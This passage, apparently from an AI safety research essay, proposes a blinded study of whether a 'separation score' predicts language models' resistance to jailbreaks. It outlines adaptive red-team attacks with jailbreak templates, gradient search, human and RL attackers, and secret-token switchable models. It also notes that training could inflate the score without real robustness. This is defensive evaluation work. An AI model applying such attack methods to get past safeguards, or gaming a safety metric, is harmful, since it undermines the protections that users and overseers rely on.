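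Before running the attacks, the researchers would publish the exact definition of the score, including the layer, token position and prompts, along with a predicted attack result for every model. Otherwise they could try many layers and report whichever happened to match the results.

A separate team would then attack the models without seeing their separation scores. The attackers would know how the researchers trained the models and would adapt their attacks to each one. For every model, they would have the same computing power and up to 1,000 attempts at each of 200 harmful goals, or as many as 16 million attempts in total. They would run the attacks on switchable models once without the secret tokens and once with them. People would check a sample of the judge's decisions for every model and every type of attack.

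The main result should be the number of attempts an attacker needs, because a strong attacker may eventually break every model. A model that typically breaks after 900 attempts is harder to attack than one that breaks after nine, but an attacker allowed 1,000 attempts would have the same success rate against both.

The final test should also include new types of attack. Researchers might use jailbreak templates and gradient search to choose between scores, then test the chosen score against human attackers and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

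Finally, the score has to add information that easier measurements don't provide. The researchers would first predict each model's attack results from its refusal rates on plain harmful and harmless requests and its results on a fixed attack set. They would then add the separation score and check whether the predictions improve. They would fit the prediction method on three model families and test it on the fourth. If the average error fell from 12 percentage points to 8, the score would be worth computing. If it fell only to 11.8, the refusal rates and fixed attacks would already contain nearly all the useful information.

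Different results would support different uses of the score:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Added separation makes models harder to attack, the placebo doesn't, and the score improves predictions for new attacks and a new model family | The score is a valid measure of robustness for this threat model and similar models |
| The score improves predictions for ordinary models, but changing separation has no effect | The score can help choose which models to test, but developers shouldn't train for it |
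| Added separation makes models harder to attack, but the score doesn't predict differences between families | Separation training is a useful defense, but scores from different families aren't comparable |
| The score predicts familiar attacks but fails on new ones or at larger budgets | The score measures resistance to familiar or weak attacks |
| The score doesn't improve on refusal rates and fixed attacks | Separation adds no useful evidence of robustness |

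Even the first result would not justify a cutoff for releasing models. To test a cutoff, researchers would have to choose it using one set of models and then attack other models that score above it. If 20 such models all withstood attack, as many as 14% of similar models could still fail (the 95% upper confidence limit).

### Uses that need no claim about robustness

Separation scores can be useful without this study. To check whether a switch works, a developer can count how often each token produces the intended behavior. If the switch fails, a separation score can help find the cause. The secret-token model had a margin of 0.131 with its three tokens and 0.031 with none, so a sudden drop of about 0.1 after a software update could mean that the server had stopped adding the tokens. Computing separation by topic or language could also show where two behaviors have begun to merge.

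A score can also help a team decide which models to attack first. In the comparison of 22 training methods, models with less separation were usually easier to attack. A team that could attack only five of 20 models might pick three with low scores and two at random, because testing only low-scoring models would never reveal a fragile model with a high score.

An imperfect predictor can be good enough for this purpose. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

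### Training to raise the score

A score that predicts robustness today may stop predicting it once developers train models to raise the score. Messick gives the example of a reading test that uses a passage some students already know well. Those students score too high because they can answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Developers could probably raise the Safety Alignment Margin in a similar way by training each mode to begin its answers with a different fixed word, because the first-token logits would then differ more between modes. But the model might be no harder to break than before for an attacker who got past the first word.

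This could happen without developers cheating. Training favors whatever change lowers the loss most easily, and a new opening word is probably easier to learn than resistance to every rewording of a request. Choosing between finished models can have the same effect, but weaker. Anyone who picks a training method by the robustness score in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, which includes separation, is partly selecting for separation.

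Training for separation might still improve robustness, although X-Boundary's extra separation did not make models harder to attack. The proposed study would test this directly by training one group of models for separation.

A developer who adds separation to the training loss should stop using the same score as evidence of safety. A second separation score, measured on different layers and prompts, would be a partial check, but training could raise both scores without making the model more robust. The developer would need to repeat the adaptive attacks on the newly trained model, since the earlier results came from models that weren't trained to score well.
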